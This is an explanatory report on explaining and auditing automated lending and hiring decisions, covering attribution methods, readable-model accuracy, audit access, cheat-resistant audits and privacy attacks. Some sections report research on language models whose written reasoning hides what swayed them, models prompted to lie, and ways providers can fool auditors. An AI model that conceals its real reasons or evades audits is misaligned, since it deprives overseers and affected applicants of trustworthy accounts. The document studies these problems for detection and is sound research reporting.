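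SHAP needs a different card, as the paper's medical example shows. A doctor plots the SHAP values for age of patients similar to her own. The values rise with age, which suggests that the model would predict a higher risk if her patient were older. But for one of these similar patients, the predicted risk falls with age, because getting older also changes the SHAP values of his other features. The proposed card therefore shows how the predictions change when only age changes, with the largest and smallest effects among the 50 most similar patients. If these two effects are far apart, the doctor should not draw conclusions from the plot.

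A lender can also restrict the model in advance to guarantee that a higher income never lowers a score, and that higher debts or more missed payments never raise one. An applicant who knows of one approved file can then be sure that the model would approve every file at least as good on all three features. Such a model is called *monotone*, and common training software can enforce this property. The guarantee has to cover the whole model. If the lender promises only that more savings won't hurt when everything else stays exactly the same, the explanation remains uninformative, because almost nobody's other circumstances do.

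### Asking a narrower question

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest answering precise questions directly, by running the model repeatedly and looking at the results, instead of using attributions.

Suppose an applicant suspects that the distance between her home and the branch affects her score. She wants to know whether living up to 5 kilometres further away would change it by 0.1 or more at any point, and the lender guarantees that the score never changes by more than 0.1 per kilometre. If there is such an effect, the score must differ from her current one over at least one of the five kilometres, so testing a randomly chosen distance has at least a 20% chance of revealing it. Ten such tests reveal it with probability at least 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If distance has no effect, the tests never show one.

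This fits within the 50 queries that Stewart wants to give every rejected person. But the number of queries rises steeply if several features may act together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a comparable question would take about 20,000 queries, which only an auditor or the lender could run. The method also requires a limit on how fast the score can change. Without one, the model could give a different score at a single distance, and random queries would almost certainly miss it.

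Asking narrow questions is therefore the best use of black-box access for most applicants. They still have to work out what to ask, and an unreliable attribution may still be a reasonable source of suspicions to test.

### Whether language models report what swayed them

A language model that screens CVs can justify its decision in fluent sentences. Many models also write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This text influences the answer, but it can leave out other factors that influenced the answer.

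*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model's explanation can omit something that influenced its answer. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions whose prompts pointed to a particular answer. In one version, the user mentioned which answer they thought was right. In another, the correct option in all the worked examples was (A). Accuracy fell by up to 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported the answer the prompt had pointed to, and only one mentioned the influence.

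Newer models, trained to reason at length, did better but still omitted most influences. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. They counted only cases in which the hint made the model switch to the suggested answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Chains of thought that omitted the hint were on average longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Further training that rewarded correct answers made the reasoning more faithful at first, but the improvement soon levelled off.

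The evaluation organisation METR objected that these hints were too easy, because a model can adopt a professor's answer without working anything out and so has nothing to write down. When METR made the hints complicated enough that the models had to work through them, the written reasoning nearly always showed that the models had used them (*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, 2025). Reading a model's reasoning may therefore help people detect elaborate misconduct, but it is less likely to protect job applicants, because a name can influence a model without any working. In the hiring experiment by Karvonen and Marks, the models never mentioned race or sex in their written reasoning, even where these affected who got an interview.

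The models in these experiments are old, and the percentages may not hold for current ones. But the problem still existed in 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 left a tool error out of its answer.

### Measuring and training honest self-reports

Counting how often explanations mention a hint tests one influence at a time. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) introduces a broader measure. A second language model lists the concepts in a question, such as a candidate's sex or experience, and rewrites the question with one concept changed. The researchers estimate how much each change affects the tested model's answers and how often its explanations cite that concept as a reason. They define faithfulness as the correlation between these two quantities.

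Suppose a screening model's decisions depend on sex with a strength of 0.30, on experience with 0.20 and on hobbies with 0.05. Sex appears in none of its explanations, experience in 90% and hobbies in 60%. The correlation between a factor's strength and how often it is cited is about −0.56, so the explanations are misleading about which factors matter most. The correlation would be 1 if sex appeared in 90% of explanations, experience in 60% and hobbies in 15%.

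Matton and colleagues applied the measure to questions about social stereotypes and to medical exam questions. They found that some explanations concealed the influence of a person's social group, and others misled about which medical evidence had influenced the answer. On the stereotype questions, the older GPT-3.5 was more faithful than the more capable GPT-4o. The measure needs only black-box access, but it depends on the second model changing one concept without altering the others. Changing the sex on a CV, for example, may also require changing the first name, sports club and military record.

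Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) instead created a case in which they knew how much each feature counted in a model's choices. In *Self-Interpretability*, they trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to choose between pairs of options, such as two flats, according to randomly generated weights for features like natural light and quiet surroundings. The models saw only examples of choices, not the weights. When the researchers asked the models how much each feature mattered, their answers correlated at roughly 0.5 with the weights they had learned. Training the models on correct self-reports for some kinds of choice raised the correlation to roughly 0.75 for other kinds. The improvement also carried over to preferences the researchers had not trained into the models.

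This is the most hopeful result for language models' self-reports, because it shows that the models have some access to what drives their choices and can learn to describe it better. But choosing between two flats based on a handful of numerical features is more like applying the loan formula than judging a CV. Even with a correlation of 0.75, a self-report can also be seriously wrong about a single feature, which may be the only one that matters to a rejected applicant.

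Researchers can bypass self-reports by tracing the computation inside the model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic did this with attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. To add 36 and 59, the model used two parallel routes, one for the approximate size of the result and one for its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. But the graphs gave the researchers a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those accounts covered only part of what happened in the model. An employer therefore could not promise every applicant such an explanation.

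### What would settle the matter

Researchers still disagree about how to test an explanation. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines a SHAP method that lenders can use for refusal letters. The method compares the applicant with an approved profile and names the features that account for most of the gap. The paper shows that this amounts to a particular test, which copies the applicant's values into the approved profile and checks whether the named features are associated with the larger drops in score. A letter written by this method will therefore do well on that test, so the test must be justified separately before a good result can count as evidence that the letter names the right reasons.

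The most convincing tests check whether an explanation serves its purpose. If a letter is supposed to help applicants get a loan, an auditor can take a sample of files, change the features named in the letter, and count how many the model then approves. If the letter is supposed to reveal discrimination, the auditor can change only the applicant's sex and check whether the explanation would have predicted the effect. The prompt-editing test in *Would this change your answer?* already works this way for language models.

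The evidence so far comes mostly from public datasets, simulations and small models. Lenders' own records would be more informative because they show which reasons lenders gave to people they refused, what had changed in those people's files when they reapplied, and whether they were then approved. If applicants who addressed the stated reasons did no better than those who addressed something else, the refusal letters would have failed at their purpose, even if the reasons had been calculated correctly.

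## What readable models cost in accuracy

A lender that decides with a short scorecard avoids most of these problems, because an applicant can follow the whole calculation. Researchers disagree about whether such a lender makes more wrong decisions. Rudin holds that readable models usually lose little or no accuracy on tabular data with meaningful features. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) makes the stronger claim that it is unclear whether high-stakes decisions ever require a black box. According to *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), most algorithms perform almost equally well when each feature means something by itself, as income and debt do.

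According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends mainly on combinations of many features. Unreadable models for tabular data have also improved quickly since 2025, so the accuracy gap between them and readable models may be growing.

Small differences matter at scale. Among 100,000 applications, one percentage point of accuracy is 1,000 decisions.

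### Rearrests and home loans

The best-known comparison concerns COMPAS, a score American courts use to predict rearrest. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) compared it with short rule lists produced by the program CORELS. The rule lists correctly predicted whether people would be rearrested within two years in 66.5% of cases on average, and COMPAS did so in 66.0%. Results varied by almost two percentage points between test sets, so the two were about equally accurate. Both are weak predictors, wrong about roughly a third of defendants, and both wrongly flagged a much larger share of Black defendants than of white ones as likely to be rearrested.

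COMPAS is only one commercial product, and a more accurate black-box model might exist. In *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction*, Zeng, Ustun and Rudin (2015) therefore compared small point systems with the strongest machine-learning methods of the time, and found that the point systems were equally accurate for many recidivism problems. Older programs for building readable decision trees did worse, so a poor result from one readable model doesn't prove that readability was the cause.

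In 2018 FICO, the company behind the main American credit score, released data on applications for home equity credit and challenged researchers to build an explainable model of default. *AI Explainability 360* (2021) describes one entry that had only two rules, each with three conditions. It was right 72% of the time, compared with about 74% for the best model of any kind. It came first in FICO's empirical evaluation, which ranked entries by how accurately (70% of the score) and how quickly (30%) data scientists could guess a model's outputs after seeing its explanations.

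A more complex readable model made up the difference in accuracy. In *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021), a two-layer additive model reached 73.8% on the same data and a neural network 73.1%, again with a variation of about two points. How much accuracy a readable model loses therefore depends on how complex a model people are expected to read. A loan officer can memorise two rules, but not a curve for each of 23 features.

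### Current results on tables

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 types of model on 51 datasets selected by hand from more than 1,000. One of the models was the explainable boosting machine (EBM), the additive model with one curve per feature and some terms for pairs of features. For yes-or-no outcomes, the paper measured the *AUC*, the chance that a model scores a random person with the outcome, such as a default, above a random person without it. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

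| What the model predicts | Linear model | EBM | Best of all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default on home equity credit (FICO's data) | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.801 |
| Serious payment trouble (*Give Me Some Credit*) | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 |
| Default on a credit card | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.788 |
| Credit risk in a German dataset | 0.780 | 0.787 | 0.796 |
| Whether a data scientist wants a new job | 0.796 | 0.801 | 0.805 |
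| Bankruptcy of Polish companies | 0.891 | 0.964 | 0.981 |
| Whether a driver accepts a shop's coupon | 0.735 | 0.807 | 0.852 |

These figures are for combinations of several tuned versions of each model, and a combination is harder to read than a single version. But the EBM with default settings scored at most 0.005 lower on these datasets.

On the four consumer credit datasets, the EBM trails the best model by 0.002 to 0.009. A gap of 0.002 means that among 100,000 pairs of one defaulter and one reliable borrower, the EBM puts about 200 more in the wrong order than the best model does. How many decisions this changes depends on the lender's threshold. On credit cards, the linear model puts 4,300 more pairs in the wrong order. The choice of readable model can matter even more. On one dataset in *XNNTab* (2025), logistic regression scored 0.358 out of 1, a decision tree 0.932 and the boosted-tree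 program XGBoost 0.974.

The loss of accuracy is substantial on the coupon data, although they come from an article on readable rules that Rudin co-wrote. The loss is larger on some physical problems. In predicting the noise of an aircraft wing section, for example, the EBM's typical error was 1.94, compared with 1.07 for the best model.

Erickson and colleagues summarise such gaps as *improvability*, the percentage by which the best model's error is lower than a given model's. Averaged over all datasets, it was 14.4% for the EBM, 30.6% for linear models and 8.3% for LightGBM, another boosted-tree program. For AUC, the error is 1 minus the score. The EBM's improvability is therefore 1% on FICO's data and 23% on the coupon data, so the average is a poor guide to the gap a particular lender would see.

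### Is the gap growing?

The main change since then is the rise of *tabular foundation models*, networks that developers train in advance, often on artificial tables. Given a lender's past loans and a new application, such a network predicts the outcome without further training. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that a model with 220 million parameters beats all earlier methods on TabArena's datasets.

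LightGBM's improvability on these datasets has risen from 8.3% to 16.4%, because the best competitor has improved. The new results don't include the EBM. If its improvability rose in the same proportion, it would now be about 22%.

On the Polish bankruptcy dataset, for example, the leading foundation models now score above 0.997, which means they misorder fewer than three of every 1,000 pairs of a failed and a surviving company. The EBM misordered 36. That gap isn't tiny, though Prior Labs warns that improvability exaggerates tiny differences between models that have almost solved a dataset. A bank that lends to companies would have good reason to want the more accurate model.

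In another study, the new models gained almost nothing. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) used survey answers from 442,067 Americans to predict who had ever had a heart attack. The EBM reached an AUC of 0.843, and the best of ten models, a foundation model, reached 0.844. Removing two features that doctors record only after heart disease is suspected, such as a chest scan, lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05, roughly fifty times the difference between those two models.

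Foundation models can also score lower than older methods. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), XGBoost scored 0.819 and 0.792 on two intensive-care databases, while TabPFN-3, the predecessor of TabPFN-3.5, scored 0.792 and 0.759.

So each side is right about some tabular datasets. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed published comparisons on real data and found that the loss in accuracy was modest for many uses, with additive models most competitive on smaller datasets. Consumer credit seems to be one of the uses where the loss is modest, perhaps because its data are so noisy. The claim of a growing gap is better supported for datasets in which many features act together.

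Most of these tests use randomly selected rows, but a lender has to judge next year's applicants. *Beyond IID* (2026) describes a benchmark of 142 datasets that includes tests on later periods and on unseen groups, such as a new hospital. Foundation models did well on datasets of up to 100,000 rows, but boosted trees and ordinary neural networks beat them on large or grouped data. TabPFN-3.5 has since narrowed that gap. The only readable model in the benchmark was a linear one, so its results don't show how well a good additive model would do.

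Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking GA2Ms* that their additive model ranked in the top third of about 30 methods on another benchmark. Its structure also gave it an advantage over LightGBM when the test data differed from the training data. This is encouraging for lenders, whose applicants change with the economy.

An additive model may also be hard to read in practice. Koike (2026) points out in *BAM* that an EBM's terms for pairs of features can be too jagged to compare with what experts know. Koike's alternative gives each pair one smooth, simple shape. On six datasets, it was as accurate as standard additive models and nearly as accurate as those with unrestricted pairs. Its accuracy depended on how many of these shapes a person had to inspect.

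### Who bears the errors

A model can be more accurate on average but less accurate for some people. Suppose 90,000 applicants belong to a majority and 10,000 to a minority. A readable model misjudges 20% of each group, for a total of 20,000 mistakes. An unrestricted model misjudges 19% of the majority and 27% of the minority, for a total of 19,800. The unrestricted model is more accurate overall, but it makes 700 more mistakes about the minority.

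In the heart study, the EBM detected 89.0% of men's past heart attacks but only 75.4% of women's. XGBoost had nearly the same gap, so the EBM's readability hadn't caused it. Bin Tareaf and colleagues then edited the EBM. Deleting every term that involved sex reduced the average gap from 12.8 points to 4.3. A gap remained because other features still accounted for much of the difference between men and women. Weakening the terms instead, and adjusting the model's constant for each sex, reduced the average gap to 1.0.

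Separate thresholds for men and women closed the gap in XGBoost just as well, so an operator doesn't need a readable model to make this repair. The EBM's advantage was that it let the researchers see that sex entered the calculation in combination with age, general health and smoking. The repair also had a drawback in both models. In the EBM, the difference between the sexes in how often a positive result was correct grew from 3.8 points to 7.0.

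Readability also makes it easier to spot a model that is accurate for the wrong reason. With the chest scan included, all ten models scored about 0.89 and looked excellent. A doctor reading the EBM's graphs would see how many points a scan adds and could object that a screening tool is for people who haven't had a scan yet.

### Images and text

Among readable models for images, concept bottleneck models come closest to matching the accuracy of ordinary networks. The x-ray model of Koh and colleagues was as accurate as an ordinary network, but their bird model was less accurate. An ordinary network identified about 82.5% of bird species correctly, compared with about 80% for the bottleneck model when its two stages were trained together. Training the stages separately makes the model more trustworthy because it prevents concept leakage, but accuracy fell to about 76%. The list of concepts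 is probably the cause, since its 112 attributes may not capture everything that separates 200 species.

No readable model that takes a whole CV or claim file as input can compete with a large language model on accuracy. Even Steerling-8B, which uses named concepts, has a part that people can't read. An employer could use a language model to extract a short list of facts, such as years of experience, and then use a scorecard to decide from those facts. Applicants could check the facts and the points, but anything missing from the list would not affect the decision.

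### Time, computing and constraints

Readable models require more human work. An EBM with 30 curves and 20 pair terms has 50 graphs. If an expert spends ten minutes on each, one review takes more than eight hours, and the lender has to repeat much of it after retraining. Most people who use machine learning never try to build a readable model, according to *The Secrets of Machine Learning*. TabArena records computing time but not the hours people spend, so it can't show how much of the remaining gap a few more days of expert work would close.

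EBMs are slow to train but fast to use. Tuning one on TabArena took about three times as long as tuning LightGBM. In the heart study, the EBM scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while the strongest foundation model took 1,154 seconds on a graphics processor.

This difference grows when an operator has to explain decisions. An EBM's explanation is already part of its calculation, but LIME may run the model on 5,000 altered copies of each file. At the speed of the foundation model in the heart study, that takes about 65 seconds per person, or seven and a half days for 10,000 refusals. TabPFN-3.5 would need about six hours for the same work. Even TabPFN-3.5 would take over five days to calculate exact Shapley values for 30 features for a single applicant.

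Lenders may also require a model to be monotone, so that an extra missed payment, for example, never raises a score. This rule can't improve the fit to past loans, but it may improve decisions about new ones. In the earlier example, a fourth missed payment seemed to help because such borrowers had guarantors. A monotone model can't reproduce that pattern, so it would be less accurate on the old loans but more accurate for new applicants without guarantors. The two-layer model for FICO's data could include such constraints and was about as accurate as the neural network.

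### Testing the cost for one lender

A lender can measure how much accuracy it would lose by using a readable model. It should tune an unrestricted model and several readable ones on the same past loans, with equal effort, and test them on applications from a later period. It should decide beforehand how large a loss it would accept, as Bin Tareaf and colleagues did when they set a margin of 0.005 in AUC. The most important results are the numbers of wrong approvals and wrong refusals at the lender's actual threshold, counted separately for each group.

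The cases on which the models disagree deserve the closest attention, because they account for the whole gap in accuracy. Suppose the models disagree about 3,000 of 100,000 applicants, and the unrestricted model is right about 2,000 of these and the readable one about the other 1,000. The gap is then one percentage point. An employee who reads some of the 3,000 files may find that many belong to seasonal workers, whose income looks low in winter. Adding yearly income as a feature could then close much of the gap. If nobody finds a pattern, the lender still knows how many extra mistakes it would accept by using a model that people can check.

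Past loans can't fully settle the question, because the lender never learned whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. To find out, it would have to approve a small random sample of applicants it would normally refuse and track whether they repay.

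## How much access an audit needs and whether it can be deceived

A lender that tests its own models has records of all its past loans and can run any version as often as it likes. An outside auditor sees only what the lender allows, and can't be sure that the answers come from the model that makes decisions about customers.

### What 400 answers can show

Suppose an auditor with black-box access submits the files of 200 men and 200 women, and the lender approves 84 of the men (42%) and 78 of the women (39%). The measured demographic parity gap is 3 percentage points, but a different sample would have given a different figure. The standard error of the gap is

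√( 0.42 × 0.58 / 200 + 0.39 × 0.61 / 200 ) ≈ 0.049

In about 95% of samples, the measured gap lies within 1.96 standard errors of the true gap, which is 9.6 points here. The true gap could plausibly range from 12.6 points in favour of men to 6.6 points in favour of women. Halving the margin requires four times as many people. A margin of 3 points would require about 2,060 people in each group, and a margin of 1 point would require about 18,500.

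Tests with pairs of files that differ only in sex need far fewer queries, but they can't reveal a gap that arises indirectly, for example because the model penalises part-time work and more women than men work part-time.

### Access, queries and computing power

Goyal and colleagues measured how much an auditor gains from deeper access, more queries and more computing power. They simulated the auditor with a small neural network trained on examples with known answers. They varied how much of the audited model this network could access, how many queries it could use and how large it was, and ran every combination 64 times.

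The table summarises the results. For the last two tasks, the AUC measures how well the auditor tells dishonest answers from honest ones, where guessing would score 0.5.

| Task | More queries or examples | Larger auditing network | Deeper access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating a fairness gap | Error falls by 4 to 10 points | Error falls by 2 to 10 points | Error falls by 1 to 3 points |
| Detecting substituted answers | Helps up to about 100 queries | Hardly helps | AUC rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average |
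| Detecting lies by language models | AUC rises by 0.17 without internal values, 0.06 with them | AUC rises by at most 0.035 | First layer adds 0.13, each further layer 0.01 or less |

For the first task, the researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data, rewarding unequal treatment in some and penalising it in others. The auditor saw the answers to between 4 and 100 queries and had to estimate the gap in treatment. Internal values added little because the gap is the difference between two averages of the model's decisions, which the auditor already sees. The benefit of computing power is probably less relevant to real audits, because the simulated auditor had to learn how to calculate the gap from the answers, whereas a real one can subtract one approval rate from the other.

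The second task was to detect when a developer answers a query with the model's response to a different input. In the loan example, the lender might receive the refused applicant's file, which scores −0.8, but return the answer for a similar file that scores 0.8. Goyal and colleagues chose substitutes this way for 1,500 classifiers. An auditor who saw only decisions could do no better than guess, however many queries they made. Seeing the score raised the AUC by 0.08 on average. The hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the one nearest the input, which may retain more information about the file, added 0.05. The layer between them added almost nothing.

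Even an AUC of 0.69 means that the auditor would often be wrong. But detection depends heavily on how carefully the developer cheats. When the researchers simply used the nearest file with the opposite decision, its score was usually close to the threshold, and an auditor who saw the scores could detect the substitution almost every time.

The third task used four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The models had to say whether simple statements such as "Bishkek is a name of a city" were true, and some prompts told them to deceive the user. The auditor saw the question and the reply but not the instruction. It reached an AUC of 0.90 with 3,000 examples and no internal values, 0.92 with 100 examples and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 examples and one hidden layer. The value of access varied between models. Using only the text of the replies, the auditor reached an AUC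 of 0.78 for Mistral and 0.91 for Gemma, so a rule based on tests of Gemma could give auditors of Mistral too little access.

These detectors performed much worse on other kinds of lie. With the most data and full access, the average AUC was 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training but 0.67 on new kinds, such as a model claiming not to know the answer to a dangerous question. On one kind, the detectors for two of the models did no better than guessing. Training on more examples often made the problem worse, perhaps because the detectors became too specialised. An auditor who wants to know whether a screening model gives false reasons for rejecting candidates therefore can't rely on a detector trained on false statements about cities.

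The first two tasks used classifiers with five inputs, far simpler than most systems an auditor would examine. The simulated auditor also learned from more than 1,000 other classifiers whose gaps or false answers the researchers knew, and no real auditor has such a collection. But the simulated auditor couldn't choose its next query based on earlier answers, read internal documents or use the model's parameters. An auditor with the parameters could run the model independently and easily spot a substituted answer. None of the tasks involved searching for rare failures, one of the main reasons Casper and colleagues wanted access to parameters.

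The exact figures therefore won't apply to a bank's model, but fairness estimates will probably still depend more on queries than on internal access, because a fairness gap is a difference in a model's outputs between groups.

### When a provider prepares for the inspection

In an audit of 200 men and 200 women, a lender whose gap is one percentage point above the permitted limit can hide the excess by altering two answers.

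A provider can also clean up whatever it expects an inspector to look at. Reuters (2025) described such a case from Meta's internal documents. In 2024, Japanese regulators were using Meta's ad library, a public, searchable database of advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, to judge how well the company was dealing with scam ads. Meta feared that the regulators would force it to verify every advertiser's identity.

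Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used most to find fraudulent ads in the library. They repeatedly ran those searches and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. The documents describe the aim as making such content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". Within a few months, staff were finding fewer than 100 such ads in a week, and none in the last four days. Japan didn't introduce the verification rule, and Meta added the method to its playbook for other markets, including the United States, Europe and India. It also made its systems recheck every ad that appeared in a new library search.

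A Meta spokesperson told Reuters that this was not misleading, because the company removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library, and fewer scam ads in the library meant fewer on the platforms. The deletions did remove real scams, but the regulators were using their searches as a sample of all the ads on the platforms, and Meta had checked that sample more thoroughly than the rest. The regulators could therefore learn little from the clean results about ads their searches didn't cover.

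### Hiding the sample from the provider

Godinot and colleagues cite this episode as a reason for their audit method, which keeps the provider from learning which cases the auditor examines. With the loan example, it would work like this:

1. The lender and the auditor agree on a large pool of files, say 1,000 men and 1,000 women.
2. The lender runs its model on all 2,000 files and stores the answers in a table. It sends the auditor a commitment to the table, so that it can't change the answers later.
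3. The auditor draws 400 files at random and retrieves their answers without revealing which ones it took.
4. The auditor calculates the gap in these 400 answers and compares it with the limit.

The third step relies on *private information retrieval*. Suppose the table contains four answers, 1, 0, 1 and 1, and the auditor wants the third. It writes the list 0, 0, 1, 0, encrypts each number separately and sends the result to the lender. The encryption lets the lender calculate with the numbers without being able to read them. The lender multiplies each answer by the corresponding encrypted number and adds up the results:

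1 × 0 + 0 × 0 + 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 1

The lender sees only encrypted numbers throughout. The auditor decrypts the total and gets the third answer.

The auditor also includes some check items, files for which it already knows the lender's real decision. If the lender has altered any of those answers, the auditor has caught it. With k check items, the chance of this is

1 − (1 − q × share of answers altered)ᵏ

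where q is the chance that the lender doesn't recognise a check item.

Suppose the limit is 5 points, the lender's real gap is 6, and the auditor has 50 check items that the lender can't recognise (q = 1).

| What the lender does | Answers altered | Chance that a check item exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the 400 files and brings their gap down to 5 points | 2 of 400 (0.5%) | 22% |
| Doesn't know the sample and brings the pool's gap down to 5 points | 10 of 2,000 (0.5%) | 22% |
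| Doesn't know the sample and removes the pool's gap entirely | 60 of 2,000 (3%) | 78% |

In the second row, the lender would still fail about half the time, because the gap in a random sample is as likely to be above the pool's gap as below it. To pass more reliably, it has to alter more answers than the limit alone would require, which makes it more likely to be caught. Making the pool larger doesn't help by itself, because the lender would alter more answers but the same share of them.

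Godinot and colleagues prove how many altered answers are enough for a provider to pass with probability 1 − δ:

(true gap − limit + √(2 ln(4/δ) / n)) × N

Here n is the size of the smaller group in the sample, and N its size in the pool. The formula gives a sufficient number, so a provider may pass with fewer. It is also very cautious. For a 95% chance of passing with 200 people per group, the square root comes to 21 points, more than twice the 9.6 points calculated earlier. A lender with a limit of 5 points couldn't leave such a margin, because a gap can't shrink below zero.

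The researchers calculated the effect for models trained on three datasets, assuming that the provider wanted to hide half of its gap. With 50 check items, hiding the sample from the provider raised the chance of detection from 68% to 90% for racial gaps in the COMPAS data, and from 20% to 36% for sex gaps in data on credit card defaults. For gaps between languages in a hate-speech dataset, it rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%, because the gap was less than one point and the smaller group made up 8% of the pool. The chance of detection roughly doubled in most settings because, in all seven, the reported number of altered answers is about enough to remove the whole gap. That is twice the share needed to hide half of it in a known sample.

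Random sampling can also cause an honest lender to fail an audit. If the lender in the example had no gap in the pool, a sample of 400 files would still show a gap of more than 5 points about a quarter of the time. An auditor enforcing a 5-point limit therefore needs a larger sample, whether or not the lender knows which files are in it.

Fetching one answer from a 128-kilobyte table, which has room for a million yes-or-no answers, took about a millisecond and 8 kilobytes of data. With an 8-gigabyte table, it took 3.6 seconds and 2.4 megabytes. These figures exclude the preparation and the computation needed to run the model on the whole pool. The provider doesn't have to change its model, and the auditor learns no more answers than in an ordinary audit.

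The method assumes that a regulator can force the provider to take part and that the pool resembles the people the system normally judges. The check items may be the hardest requirement to meet. An auditor can get them from an online service by using it like any other customer, but a lender doesn't give out decisions so freely. The auditor could instead build the pool from past applicants and privately ask some of them for their decision letters. The lender would recognise everyone in the pool but wouldn't know who had shared a letter. If the auditor didn't have good check items, the lender could run a fairer model on the pool than on its customers, and the auditor wouldn't notice.

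### What a passed audit leaves open

Even if every answer is honest, the provider can change its model after the audit. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much unfairness a company could then add without contradicting any answer it gave the auditor. The gap can widen by at least

(N − B) / s

where N is the number of people whose decisions the company could reverse to widen the gap, B is the number the auditor checked, and s is the size of the larger group.

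Suppose a lender approves 420 of 1,000 men and 390 of 1,000 women. To widen the gap, it could approve the 580 men it refused and refuse the 390 women it approved, so N is 970. If the auditor checks 400 of these 970 people, the lender can still reverse the other 570 decisions, which would widen the gap by 57 percentage points, from 3 to 60.

An auditor normally wants a sample that also represents the lender's customers. Suppose the sample must contain 200 men and 200 women, and its gap must be within two points of the true gap. The sample can then include at most 210 of the 970 people, and the gap can grow by 76 points.

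These results assume that the company can deploy a model flexible enough to give any pattern of answers, and that nobody audits it again. Most models are less flexible. In experiments with logistic regression on the COMPAS data, Verma and colleagues found that the gap could hardly widen once the auditor had checked more than about 50 people. The loan formula is even less flexible, because it has only four numbers and the scores of four suitable files determine it completely. A further advantage of simple models is that an auditor can infer more about everyone else from the people already checked.

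A lender would also struggle to hide a 60-point gap, since its approval records would show it. Verma and colleagues studied only one-off audits and left repeated audits and monitoring of deployed systems to future work. If the lender had sealed its model cryptographically and sent a proof with every refusal, it couldn't switch models unnoticed.

### What companies and auditors still dispute

Companies resist giving auditors deeper access because it could expose trade secrets and private data. Auditors reply that they can't audit properly without it. Goyal and colleagues think both sides pay too little attention to data and computing power, which can sometimes replace access. They recommend that rules specify access, data and computing power for each purpose of an audit.

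For fairness gaps, the companies have a good case. An auditor who can submit 20,000 files per group learns more about a gap than one who sees the internal values for 200. But decisions alone gave the simulated auditor no way to detect dishonest answers. Godinot and colleagues' method still needs no internal values, because its check items give the auditor some true answers for comparison. A regulator could therefore start with a hidden sample and demand internal access if the check items reveal a discrepancy. For lies by language models, the evidence supports giving auditors access to at least one hidden layer, but it doesn't show that this will reveal kinds of lie they haven't seen before.

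The most useful evidence would come from real systems with known faults. A bank could give a regulator several copies of its credit model, some with a fault added on purpose, such as a penalty for one postcode. Independent teams with different levels of access, query limits and computing budgets would then try to find the faults. Goyal and colleagues mention a similar test on a language model with a hidden objective. A team with access to the parameters and training data discovered the objective, but a team that could only query the model did not. A test on credit or hiring models should also record how much of the model each team could reconstruct, because companies fear having their models copied.

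## What disclosure gives away: personal data, the model and room for gaming

A lender has paid for the data and staff behind its model, so it objects if a rival can copy the model from its explanations for almost nothing. Fraud investigators have a stronger complaint, because their rules stop working once people know them. Suppose an insurer checks every claim above 5,000 euros made within 30 days of a policy's purchase. If it publishes the rule, fraudsters will wait until day 31, and honest customers will gain little. X's release of its spam rules had this drawback, because spammers can see which replies the detector skips.

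Privacy researchers worry that an explanation sent to a new applicant may reveal something about the past customers whose records trained the model, who never asked for the explanation and won't benefit from it. Disclosure is also hard to undo. A lender that has said too little can publish more later, but it can't take back a formula or a customer's record it has already revealed.

### Finding out who was in the training data

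*Membership inference* is an attack in which someone who already has a person's record tests whether it was in a model's training data. With a lender's model, a positive result would reveal that the person once borrowed there, and with a model trained on a cancer clinic's patients, it would reveal a diagnosis.

The attack exploits the fact that many models fit their training examples better than new ones. Training pushes the decision boundary, where yes turns into no, away from those examples, so people in the training data tend to be further from the boundary than similar people outside it. A counterfactual explanation gives away roughly this distance, because it describes a file just across the boundary. Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel (2022), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse*, turned this into a rule:

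guess "member" if distance(file, counterfactual) ≥ τ

The attacker chooses the cut-off τ. In a more elaborate version, the attacker trains similar models to learn which distances are normal for people outside the training data.

Feature attributions can also reveal whether a person was in the training data. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) examines explanations that list the model's slope for each feature. Large and uneven slopes suggest that the person is close to the decision boundary, where a small change in a feature alters the output a lot, and therefore that they were not in the training data.

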